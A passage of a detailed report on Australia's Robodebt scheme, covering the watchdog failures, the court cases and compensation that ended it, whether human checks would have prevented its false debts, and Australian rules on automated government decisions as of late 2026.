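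The allegations in that chapter are almost identical. On 16 January, both women had kept quiet about the 2014 advice, and on 1 March both had taken part in sending the false explanation. Halbert had settled the wording of the reply. She had also acted in Wilson's job for part of early 2015, when DSS was objecting to averaging, so she already had some familiarity with the subject.

The Royal Commission identified Wilson as the person who withheld the advice on 23 February, and she had handled the 2015 dispute with DHS herself. Her best defence is that the explanation matched what DSS had believed in March 2015, after Mark Withnell falsely assured its officers that averaging was no longer part of the plan. But she could not still have believed this by March 2017, because DHS had told her in January that it was averaging and had then taken her through the system's screens. The Royal Commission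 thought she had known even earlier, as it found that she had attended a DSS forum on 9 March 2016 where Scott Britton of DHS showed slides disclosing the method.

### The April 2017 report

Glenn sent Pratt a draft on 10 March, two days after Carney's ruling. DHS was a party to Carney's case, so it already had the answer to the legal question troubling Glenn's office. The Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman seems not to have known about any of the AAT decisions.

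In his reply to the draft, Pratt wrote that DSS was satisfied the system met legislative requirements. He had not seen the 2014 advice and did not ask whether any advice existed. Glenn relied heavily on the letter and published it as an appendix to his report in April.

In his report, Glenn criticised the letters, the missing phone number, the poor planning and the burden on recipients, and DHS fixed many of these problems. His office had also questioned in the draft whether the scheme was lawful, but The New Daily (2023) reported that it removed those passages from the final version. Glenn told the Royal Commission that his team had doubts, and that he should have referred DHS to the AAT to settle the question.

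The departments' deception made Glenn's job harder, and he had a written assurance from the head of the department responsible for the law. But by 1 March his investigators had the minute mentioning legislation, two inconsistent pieces of advice, and an explanation that there was no conflict between them. They could have got their own legal advice, used their powers to compel answers, demanded the missing instructions, or published their doubts. The Royal Commission made this last point against Glenn in a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, and concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good".

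The Ombudsman's report did harm because it gave officials and ministers an independent source to point to. Both departments cited it, along with Pratt's assurance, when people questioned the scheme. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, used its language to deflect criticism. Michael Keenan, who took over from Tudge in December 2017, received a brief that credited the Ombudsman with conclusions he had not reached. Keenan said he had relied on the report. As late as 2026, even the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the Ombudsman had determined that the system complied with legislation, when the statement about legislation was Pratt's.

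### The doubts that came back in 2018

On 20 July 2017, the barrister Peter Hanks presented a legal argument against averaging at an administrative law conference. A DHS lawyer in the audience emailed a summary to Musolino, who sent Kathryn Campbell her own version that evening. DHS did not seek outside advice, and the next month it resumed averaging for people who had not replied. The Ombudsman's office did not reopen the legal question either.

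In an academic article published in April 2018, Carney argued that the debts had no legal proof behind them. DSS officials read the article, and it strengthened the concerns that led them to ask Clayton Utz for advice that July. In October the Ombudsman's office began checking whether DHS had carried out the 2017 recommendations. Michael Manthorpe was now the Ombudsman, and the draft report he sent to Leon in February 2019 had a section on legality.

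Leon met Manthorpe on 1 March. A week later she wrote to him that, in DHS's view, "the legal position in relation to the program is not uncertain", and raised concerns about commenting while the question was before a court. On 13 March he told her he would remove the section.

On 27 March Leon received draft advice from the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS) that a recipient who was suing over averaging had good prospects of success. Two days later Manthorpe sent her the final version of his report, without the section on legality. She did not tell him that her earlier statement was wrong. The Royal Commission found that her silence denied him the chance to reconsider, and did not accept that she had made the request out of real concern for the court case. Leon may not deserve all the blame, since staff had prepared the email for her and Manthorpe had given way within a fortnight, on the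 word of the agency he was investigating.

### The other watchdogs

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) could have cut off the scheme's data. Its officers commit an offence if they disclose a taxpayer's information without a legal exception, and the ATO relied on the exception for administering social security law. It argued that it did not have to know exactly how DHS used the data or whether DHS was following that law. The Royal Commission doubted this and thought there was a serious question about whether the disclosures were lawful. DHS had also kept old matches that its own protocol required it to destroy. Without them, it could not have pursued debts from several past years at once.

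The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces privacy law, received $4.7 million over four years to oversee the privacy effects of a related data-matching programme. It carried out three narrow assessments relevant to Robodebt rather than a formal investigation, which would have given it the power to compel DHS to hand over records. The Royal Commission considered its approach "too muted".

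The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees legal work across the federal government, came closer to the central problem. Agencies must report significant legal issues to it, and in the first week of January 2017 it asked DHS whether Robodebt was one. The office's staff had formed a preliminary view that it was. Sara Samios, an official at the office, then spoke to Musolino, who told her there was no significant legal issue, and the office dropped the matter. Nobody made a note of the conversation. Samios agreed that it would have taken two minutes to confirm it by email, which would at least have made Musolino put her view in writing.

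The office could not have forced DHS to file a report, but it did not ask DSS, where several people knew about the 2014 advice. The Royal Commission thought the scheme might have ended earlier if DHS had reported the issue.

A Senate committee held public hearings on Robodebt in 2017 and recommended that the government suspend the online system until it had made its procedures fair. A Senate committee can question officials and publish evidence, but the government does not have to follow its recommendations.

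### Why court cases succeeded

DHS or DSS could respond to any of these inquiries with a partial answer, or none, and continue the scheme. But in a court case, the government had to file a defence, and its lawyers needed an arguable one.

Madeleine Masterton, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, asked the Federal Court on 4 February 2019 to review her debt. DHS recalculated the debt five days later and later wiped it. That left the court with little to decide, so the case could have ended without a ruling. The Royal Commission described DHS's actions as part of a strategy to avoid a decision on averaging and to keep the government from having to "show its hand".

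DHS wiped Masterton's debt, but this did not save the scheme because the department had already had to ask lawyers about her chances of winning. In March, the government's own law practice, AGS, gave DHS draft advice that also recommended consulting senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about Robodebt as a whole. DHS had avoided getting an outside opinion like this since January 2017.

Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, for Deanna Amato, on 6 June. DHS recalculated her debt too, but because it had taken her tax refund, she could still claim interest. This probably made her case harder to dispose of than Masterton's.

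DHS still took five months after the AGS advice to brief the Solicitor-General, whose opinion arrived on 24 September. Leon gave it to Stuart Robert, the responsible minister, on 29 October, and DSS received it on 7 November. Leon said Robert first responded that "legal advice is just advice". Robert did not remember the conversation, and the Royal Commission attached no significance to the remark. In October a barrister had advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 8 November Robert told Leon to stop using PAYG data to raise debts, and he announced the change on 19 November.

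Debts based only on averaging ended nine and a half months after Masterton's application, even though no judge had ruled on the method after a contested hearing. The earlier delay, from 2016 to early 2019, is harder to explain with certainty, but several obstacles are clear. Only a person with a debt could bring a case. The debts were usually worth a few thousand dollars, far less than the cost of Federal Court litigation, so the person needed free legal help. Many of those best able to argue against averaging had already won at the AAT and had nothing left to sue over, and DHS could wipe the debt of anyone who did sue.

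Justice Murphy of the Federal Court later wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the AAT's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the passage.

### Refunds and compensation

A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began on the day of Robert's announcement and meant the government could no longer settle with one person at a time.

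On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Services Australia later said it would reduce any of these debts still outstanding to zero, according to the Ombudsman's account reproduced by barnoldlaw. The scheme closed altogether on 30 June.

The totals depend on what each source counts:

| What is being counted | Figure | Source |
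|---|---|---|
| Money wrongly recovered | More than $750 million, from 381,000 people | The New Daily (2023) |
| Unfounded debts raised | 794,000, against 526,000 people | Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* |
| Debts the government had to repay or write off | $1.751 billion | Carney |

The first and last figures imply that the government cancelled about $1 billion that it had demanded but never collected. The average refund was a little under $2,000.

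The refunds returned people's own money but did not compensate them for the years they had been without it, or for the distress. To settle the class action, the government agreed in November 2020 to pay a further $112 million, including legal costs. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. Shared among hundreds of thousands of eligible people, this was a few hundred dollars each at most.

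The people who settled the class action did not know what officials had known. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents that the government had not handed over in the case. North Coast Voices reported that the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024 to allege misfeasance in public office. Misfeasance is a civil wrong in which an official deliberately or recklessly misuses public power, so the evidence about early legal warnings mattered much more to this claim than to the first.

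The government settled again in September 2025, agreeing to pay $475 million in compensation. The settlement cost $548.5 million in total, and the difference presumably went on legal and administrative costs. According to Carney, the government has had to repay, write off or pay in compensation a total of $2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission calculated in 2023 that Robodebt had lost money. The government had budgeted to save $4.772 billion. It saved about $406 million and spent about $971 million running the scheme and winding it back, for a net cost of roughly $565 million. The 2025 settlement nearly doubled that cost. In 2026 the government planned to exempt the new compensation payments from tax.

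## Would keeping the officers' checks have prevented the harm?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm" the scheme did. Raymond Sun, a lawyer also quoted in the article, took the basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop", meaning a person somewhere in the automated process. The commission also blamed careless design and the suppression of concerns.

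Keeping the officers' checks could have limited the harm. Officers worked slowly, which restricted how many people DHS could pursue, and they looked for pay records before deciding that someone owed money.

### How much the officers' pace would have prevented

Officers would have finished about 88,000 files between July 2015 and November 2019 at Glenn's figure of 20,000 a year, or about 132,000 at Jan Bailey's estimate of 30,000. Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts from Robodebt. Even if every file had led to one unfounded debt, officers would have raised at most about a sixth as many.

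The officers' slow pace would have protected recipients only if DHS had kept the old procedure as well as the old number of staff. Officers were slow because they had to write to employers, wait for payroll records and enter the figures for each fortnight. On the rough estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes a case, DHS would have needed about 2,500 officers to keep up with 20,000 notifications a week. If they had only had to look at an average and approve it, at perhaps 15 minutes a case, about 130 could have done the job. DHS expected to save $1.1 billion, so it could easily have paid 130 people.

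### What employers' records would have changed

By late January 2017, 99,404 people had OCI debts that relied on averaging. Under the old process, between 17 and 25.5 per cent of the discrepancies that DHS followed up had led to no debt. At that rate, an officer's inquiries would have cleared roughly 17,000 to 25,000 of these people. The number would probably have been higher, because officers used to investigate the most suspicious files and DHS put the rest through the OCI. Many others would have owed much less than the system calculated.

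*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when DHS calculated OCI debts and notified people of them. DHS therefore issued debts based on incorrect data without reviewing them.

Officers could not have settled every case, because some employers had closed or lost their records. The old guidelines let an officer average income once everything else had failed, and some of those debts may have been invalid too. The Federal Court's declaration in Deanna Amato's case depended on what evidence the government had, so by that reasoning it doesn't matter whether an officer or a computer calculated the average.

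### Officers following the same rule

A competing explanation is that the averaging rule caused the harm, and officers would have produced the same debts if DHS had told them to apply it. The rule divided an income total by 26, which anyone could do with a calculator. Murray and colleagues point out that the OCI followed simple rules and used no machine learning, which made its harms "entirely predictable from the outset".

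DHS had already tried this in the officer-run version of 2015–16. The table compares it with the other ways of combining staff, software and evidence.

| | DHS had to look for fortnightly evidence | An average was enough if the recipient did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Officers handled each case | Before July 2015: about 20,000 files a year, with averaging as a last resort | 2015–16: wrong debts, limited by the number of staff |
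| Software handled most cases | Not tried | From 2016: wrong debts on a mass scale |

Automation could probably have been fairly safe with a different rule in place of averaging, which was unsafe even when officers applied it. Software could have found the discrepancies, written to recipients and then to their employers, and raised a debt only once fortnightly income figures arrived. DHS would still have needed staff to read the replies and chase missing ones, and it would have had to drop many cases. But it would not have demanded $2,754 from Deanna Amato when she owed $1.48.

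Supporters of the commission's explanation can reply that averaging was an old practice. Morrison's (2026) *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* cites the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report in support of his evidence on this point. If officers had averaged for years with few complaints, averaging alone cannot explain what went wrong after 2015.

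But in July 2015 DHS stopped searching for evidence before averaging income. This removed both a safeguard and most of the officer's job, so the two explanations are partly about the same decision. The averaging rule still deserves more of the blame, because it was producing wrong debts a year before the software was introduced and greatly increased their number.

### Savings and attitudes to recipients

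Some writers think the reasons for adopting the scheme matter more than how it worked. Catherine Holmes, whose report IDM quotes, wrote of "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers" who wanted savings. Murray and colleagues cite the commission's account of Scott Morrison's image as a "welfare cop" who would deal with people "rorting", or cheating, the system. They think the scheme rested on a bias towards seeing recipients as potential cheats and social services as a place to find savings.

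In *A failure of artificial intelligence*, Graycar and Masters (2021) call the process "malign" and say the government meant it, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise people on welfare. They wrote before the Royal Commission, and the internal emails that have come out since do not support their claim about intent. The officials who designed Robodebt wrote about savings, backlogs and paperwork. They gave little thought to what would happen to someone who could not find a payslip from 2011, which is closer to indifference than malice.

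The dates also don't fit well with an explanation that starts with the minister. Jason Ryman and his colleagues at DHS were promoting the idea by mid-2014, before Morrison became Minister for Social Services that December. His reputation may explain why DHS put averaging at the top of its list for him, but not where the idea came from.

Jacob Priergaard, a scholar of public administration whose work Carney discusses, offers an explanation that fits the dates better. The Cabinet committee that controls spending required departments to find savings. DHS delivered payments but could not change the policy behind them, which DSS controlled. DHS therefore had only two main ways to save money: running its services more cheaply and recovering more from recipients, and Robodebt was expected to do both.

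This pressure makes it harder to imagine DHS keeping the officers' checks. With them, DHS could not have offered the government $1.1 billion in savings, and ministers might have rejected the proposal or asked for something else. The pressure would also have affected any officers who stayed. "Craig Simpson" described a spreadsheet from 2015, when people still handled every case, that ranked staff by how many debts they raised.

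Pressure for savings did not have to produce false debts. As long as officers had to look for pay records first, a government that wanted to recover more money had to pay for more reviews. Once an average of someone's income was enough to raise a debt, the government could raise more debts without gathering more evidence.

### Did staff trust the computer too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* discusses it as a possible reason why so many people recognised the scheme's flaws but did not challenge its results. The article suggests that people's discomfort with uncertainty was likely one factor among many.

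There is little direct evidence of automation bias in Robodebt. The clearest possible example is from November 2016, when an officer decided that Ms H had worked for one business all year, although a document on her file gave the date she left. The officer may have trusted the system too much, but may also have been in a hurry or following instructions, since the January 2017 whistleblower said DHS did not let officers check the system's results against evidence the department already had.

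Much of the other evidence suggests the opposite. Colleen Taylor, Simpson and Luke Baker all distrusted the debts and told their managers. They needed permission to act on what they could see, not a warning about over-reliance on computers.

Senior officials were more trusting, but what they trusted was mostly the tax office's data. Ryman was questioning the need to verify that data in April 2014, more than two years before the OCI existed, and Mark Withnell thought a mismatch between two sets of records already suggested a debt. These were mistakes about what a yearly total could prove, and officials could have made them with paper files.

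A researcher could test for automation bias by giving two groups of officers the same files, showing only one group the system's figure, and comparing their decisions. The inquiries had to rely on emails and people's memories, from which it is hard to tell whether officers trusted the computer, were obeying instructions or lacked time. Automation bias remains a plausible explanation for some individual decisions, but it is not needed to explain why the scheme went ahead or lasted.

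### Income apportionment

Another Centrelink practice, income apportionment, is a better test of whether officers with payslips would have kept the department within the law. Officials used it when they knew how much an employer had paid someone but not which days the person had worked. If the pay period overlapped two Centrelink fortnights, they divided the pay between the two fortnights.

In *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, distinguished apportionment from Robodebt's averaging. The main difference is the evidence. Robodebt started from a total that might cover a whole year, while apportionment started from a payslip that might cover a week.

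Matthew Chaplin's case shows how the overlap arose. His Centrelink fortnights began on a Thursday, but his employer's pay weeks ran from Monday to Sunday. Every second payslip therefore covered three days in one fortnight and four in the next.

Suppose someone with the same pay cycle earns $400 from Monday to Wednesday, loses the job, and starts on Newstart on the Thursday. They earned nothing while on benefits and owe nothing. An official who has only the weekly payslip might spread the $400 evenly over seven days, which would put four-sevenths of it, or $228.57, in the first fortnight on Newstart. At the late-2016 rates, this produces a false debt of $62.29. Averaging produced a false debt of $5,233.80 in the earlier example of a worker who lost a job halfway through the year.

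Under the High Court of Australia's ruling in Chaplin's case, the whole $400 would instead count in the fortnight the person received it. Because the employer would pay it on the second Thursday of the person's time on Newstart, the debt would rise to $162.60. So the lawful method could be less accurate than the unlawful one. An officer who rang the employer and asked which days the person had worked would correctly find that there was no debt.

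Apportionment lasted far longer than Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's Investigation* (2023) says it ran from at least 2003 until the law changed on 7 December 2020. The Department of Social Services' statement *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* traces it to the early 1990s and calls it "a genuine misinterpretation of the law".

Counts of those affected vary widely. Services Australia had identified about 100,000 potentially affected cases by February 2023, according to a second report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) includes everyone whose debts Centrelink may have calculated in this way.

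For most of this period, officers handled debts case by case with pay records in front of them. The calculations were partly automated, and Carney blames Services Australia's computer systems for applying the law incorrectly. But people worked with these figures for at least 17 years without stopping the error. An officer could read and enter a payslip correctly and still follow a department-wide instruction that misread the Act.

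The errors seem to have been smaller. The government put the median affected debt at $330, while the average Robodebt refund was a little under $2,000. These are different measures, and part of a $330 debt might have been genuine. But a payslip covers a much shorter period than a yearly total, so an official using one can't misplace someone's wages by as much.

The agencies were slow to deal with the problem even after Robodebt. They had worked on it since 2021 but did not tell the Ombudsman until February 2023. Parliament then settled most of the legal question in the government's favour. Under the 2025 legislation, past decisions are no longer invalid merely because officials apportioned income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). People can apply for up to $600 for each eligible debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Public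 statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026).

Keeping the officers' checks would have prevented most of Robodebt's large false debts, because officers would have gathered better evidence. The checks would not reliably have stopped the department from misreading the law.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments now require a person to oversee automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these requirements can make things worse. It examines 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The European Union, for example, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-risk cases, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.

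Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green reviewed studies of how people interact with algorithms and concludes that the vast majority suggest this. Even official guidance that cites such research usually warns that people rely too heavily on a computer's advice.

The second objection is that if oversight looks reassuring but does not work, a government can use it to justify adopting a faulty system. When the system makes an error, the agency or the company that sold the software can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

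Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would have to explain why the algorithm suited the decision and give evidence that any human oversight would work. It would publish this justification, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the proposal through a democratic process. If the algorithm violated basic rights or did not suit the task, the government could not use it, even with a person checking every result.

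Robodebt's early history fits Green's argument poorly, because DHS removed people from the process and did not win approval for the OCI by promising that officers would check each debt. Its later history fits better. After bad publicity in 2017, DHS restored some human checks but went back to averaging the income of people who did not reply. The changes helped some recipients, but they also made it easier to defend a scheme whose central rule had not changed.

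Green's evidence applies only partly to the old compliance officers. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a computer's assessment of a defendant. That person approves or rejects an existing answer, whereas a compliance officer before 2015 started with a discrepancy, not a debt, and investigated the facts.

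A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but an officer could find out what someone had earned in March 2012 by asking the employer. An officer who collected the pay records first also had no computer-generated debt to be swayed by. Research on people who approve predictions is therefore little help in judging whether people can gather evidence. But that research is a good reason to doubt that DHS could have fixed Robodebt by having 130 officers approve averages, with 15 minutes for each one.

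Others have defended human decisions for reasons that Green's evidence does not settle. According to Carney, the Royal Commission endorsed a submission that called human discretion and judgement "a vital component" of social services and in some cases favoured partial automation, with a person making the final decision. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who examined the data matching for the commission, told it that a trustworthy system needed "human agency at its centre". A person who often misses errors can still learn that a recipient has just had a baby or left a violent partner, and can delay a demand. Green accepts that some decisions need this kind of individual judgement.

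Green's alternative also has weaknesses. Robodebt went through a form of institutional approval, in which DHS wrote a proposal and Cabinet ministers approved it, but the ministers were misled about what it involved. Publishing the proposal would have been an improvement, because outsiders might have noticed that averaging conflicted with the law, as David Mason at DSS had within a week. But if DHS had published the version that Ryman edited, readers would have been wrongly told that the way income was assessed would not change.

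### Carney's case for structural change

Carney agrees that public hearings before an independent body would probably give enough protection before a system starts. He thinks governments will not agree to them because of the cost, delay and politics. A measure that promises billions in savings will stay secret until the Budget, so consulting recipients beforehand is also unrealistic.

He argues for going beyond individual appeals largely because of the scheme's speed. He calculates that only about one in every 2,000 Robodebts reached the external tribunal. DHS could send as many notifications in a week as officers used to handle in a year, so even an excellent tribunal would have seen too few of the debts, and seen them too late.

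He also asks what would happen to a future scheme that had all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. In 2014 and 2015, DSS was telling DHS that averaging needed new legislation. If Parliament had passed it, a casual worker could still have been told to repay money when they had not been overpaid in any ordinary sense. But Amato's lawyers would have had no unlawful method to challenge, and the court case that ended the scheme might have failed. Parliament can also change the law in the government's favour after the event, as it did with the 2025 legislation on apportionment.

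Carney's remedies are therefore aimed at the government as well as at the software:

- Agencies should introduce large automated savings measures as trials, and the Department of Finance should accept that the savings may shrink.
- A regulator with powers of enforcement should look for harm itself, without waiting for complaints.
- People should be able to obtain the code behind decisions about their welfare payments.
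- Regulation should respond to the harm a system does, and not sort systems into high and low risk in advance.

Apportionment is his example of the last of these. Errors of a few dollars in the wrong fortnight built up over years and affected a great many people, though each one looked like a low risk. In a separate lecture, Carney treats apportionment and Robodebt as the same kind of failure, and argues that law reform has done more to address individual grievances than to prevent another such scheme.

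A powerful regulator would have helped if it had been willing to use its powers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could already demand documents in 2017, but still relied on DSS's assurance about the law. A trial is not enough by itself either. DHS ran one with 2,600 people in 2015 and measured how they responded and how many debts resulted, but did not check whether the debts were right.

DHS could have done so with little staff time. Suppose it had picked 400 of those people at random and had officers get their fortnightly pay records from employers. If a quarter of the averaged debts were wrong, the sample would have estimated that share to within about four percentage points. At 4 hours 50 minutes a case, the work would have taken one officer about a year, or a dozen officers about a month.

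## Must Australian agencies now keep a person in automated decisions?

As of early December 2026, no general Australian law requires federal agencies to have a person make, check or be able to change an automated decision. Some Acts call for human judgement on particular questions, and courts can set aside an unlawful decision whether a person or a program made it.

Social security law expressly allows automation. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision they could make, and treats the result as the head's own decision. Services Australia could therefore still raise debts by computer. Under the *Prygodicz* ruling, it needs better evidence of a person's fortnightly earnings than an average of tax data alone, but no general rule requires an officer to collect or look at that evidence.

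### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations directly about automation. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". It also said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to seek review. Departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automation and how it works, and should make business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

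In recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would look at the systems' technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation does not mention lawfulness, which was Robodebt's central problem.

The commission valued human judgement, but neither recommendation mentions a human decision-maker. An agency could fully comply with 17.1 using a system that no employee could overrule, as long as people could apply for some kind of review.

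Publishing the business rules might have been the most useful of these measures in 2016. Jason Ryman could remove references to averaging from a Cabinet proposal, but the software still had to divide income by the number of fortnights, and an outside lawyer who read its rules would have seen that.

### Three years of considering

In November 2023 the government accepted that it should consider a legal framework for automated decision-making, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. This did not commit it to creating one.

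The Attorney-General's Department then consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), lists "clear pathways for human intervention", including ways to replace incorrect decisions, among the safeguards people wanted. Seventeen of the 20 survey respondents thought it very important that a human could fix an automated error. None wanted looser rules for computers than for officials, though 20 volunteers cannot represent the country.

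In July 2026 the Australian Government announced in a joint release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, that the Attorney-General would "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies. The release included no promise of legislation and no date. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said there should be "always a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making", as quoted in The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. That person could be an officer who examines each case or a departmental secretary who never sees any of them.

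### The rules agencies have now

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, tells departments what to include when they want a new law to authorise automation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says a computer system needs express authority from Parliament to make decisions under legislation. The law must also identify, by position, the person ultimately responsible, usually the minister or the head of the agency. The law treats the computer's decisions as that person's.

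This makes someone answerable for the decision but does not require a person to take part in it. Kathryn Campbell could have been the named person for every Robodebt notice without opening a file. The guidance is stricter about discretionary decisions. Departments should consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a law that would automate decisions involving judgement, and Senate committees will examine whether fixed criteria would prevent cases from being decided on their individual merits. OPC describes its notes as a starting point for agencies, and they are not binding law.

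Two other documents apply to automation more widely. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to good practice, updated in March 2025, is voluntary. The government's policy on artificial intelligence, updated in December 2025, is mandatory and requires agencies to name an accountable official for each use. But Chaney (2026) points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that the policy covers only AI, while most automated government decisions come from ordinary software that follows fixed rules. On that reading, the policy would not have applied to Robodebt.

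The review system has changed more. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024, and the Act that created it requires the tribunal to publish decisions involving significant conclusions of law. The Act also restored the Administrative Review Council, which the government had stopped funding in 2015. A ruling like Terry Carney's March 2017 decision should now reach the public, and the council could notice if there were several similar rulings.

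In the new tribunal, as in the old one, a person can look at the evidence for a welfare debt and replace the decision. But the tribunal generally has only the powers that the original decision-maker had. If an Act gives nobody the power to depart from a computer's result, a tribunal member may not have that power either.

### The privacy duty that starts on 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and companies to disclose their use of automated decisions. If an organisation uses personal information in a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, its privacy policy must say so and describe the kinds of information it uses and the kinds of decisions the program makes. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision that a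 person then makes.

The reform does not give Australians a right to a human decision. Chan's commentary calls it a transparency obligation and contrasts it with European law. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains that the European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions made without any human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a listed exception applies. When an exception applies, people must still be able to challenge the decision.

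Better disclosure would still be an improvement. Only four of at least 23 federal agencies using automated decision-making explicitly said so on their websites, according to an article reproduced in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The privacy regulator was still preparing guidance on the new duty in June 2026, LSJ reported.

The duty would have done little to help Mr S, the security guard who received a debt notice the day after he confirmed his yearly income. DHS could have met it by stating in its privacy policy that it used tax data to calculate debts, but Mr S needed to know that DHS was about to average his income and that he could prevent this by entering fortnightly figures.

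### When an Act calls for judgement

An agency can break the law by leaving people out of a decision if an Act gives it discretion. This happened after Robodebt ended, under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules by which job seekers can lose their payments for not doing required activities such as looking for work. In 2022 Parliament gave decision-makers at Services Australia more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. Nobody updated the "predominantly automated" system to match, and it went on stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

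Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments* reports that the Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. After a second critical report in December 2025, the employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government set aside $44 million to fix the framework. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) says most of this would go towards "human decision-makers" who could consider individual circumstances.

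The law sometimes requires a person, or at least something that can weigh individual circumstances, which a fixed rule cannot do. But whether someone was overpaid under the income test depends on facts and arithmetic, and a program with the right fortnightly figures could get the answer right every time. An argument based on discretion would therefore have been weak against Robodebt.

Even when people are available to check automated decisions, they also may not do so. In October 2023 a computer at the Department of Home Affairs cancelled the bridging visa of a man the Ombudsman calls Mr D. He had won his protection visa case in one part of the tribunal. A second part then said it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case, and the department recorded that outcome without the reason. Because of that entry, the system wrongly treated him as never having made a valid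 application for review.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told him to apply for a new visa, then rejected his first two applications, one on the ground that nobody had revoked the cancellation. His employer had suspended him and the family had no income. Officials had all the information they needed but took more than two months to correct the mistake. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, recommended in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) that the department review the delay and its safeguards, and the department agreed. He also said that agencies in general must be willing to consider that an automated result could be wrong.

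### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. Monique Ryan, another independent, seconded it. According to *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026), Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 but had not implemented them.

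The bill would not give agencies any new power to automate. It would regulate automation that other laws allow, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, summarises its main provisions. Those that bear on human oversight and review are:

- Agencies generally could not automate discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.
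- They would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision.
- For high-risk uses, a person would have to be able to override the system.
- People affected would receive notice and a meaningful explanation, and would keep their avenues of review.
- The Ombudsman would gain powers to review and audit automated systems, which a public register would list.

Kate Chaney MP's policy paper of March 2026 went further on two points. It proposed that a person should have to check high-risk decisions as well as being able to override them. It also proposed that an external reviewer should be able to remake such a decision by hand, because sending the case back through the same program may only produce the same answer. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) promises "mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions" and a fast right to review.

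Under Robodebt, most recipients either never replied or confirmed the ATO's figure. An officer who could override those debts but didn't have to check them would have had no reason to open the files. The ban on automating discretion might not have covered averaging either, since DHS presented it as a calculation. The risk assessment and the audits would have had a better chance of finding the problem, provided that whoever did them compared some averaged debts with real payslips.

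The bill has not become law. OPAX listed it as before Parliament, with no recorded votes, on the day Chaney introduced it. A private member's bill has little chance of passing the House without government support, and the government had announced its own framework seven weeks earlier.

### The aged care tool

Chaney's main example was the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses to decide what help older people get. An assessor meets the person and enters their answers and the clinical findings. One algorithm then sets the person's funding classification. Another determines how urgently they need help from Support at Home, the programme that pays for care in people's own homes.

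The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the aged-care assessment tool in April 2026 and reported on 26 October that the law gave assessors no authority to replace its decisions, even when they judged an outcome clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had run the tool unreasonably, and called it a "technological black box". *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (Calder, 2026) summarises the report.

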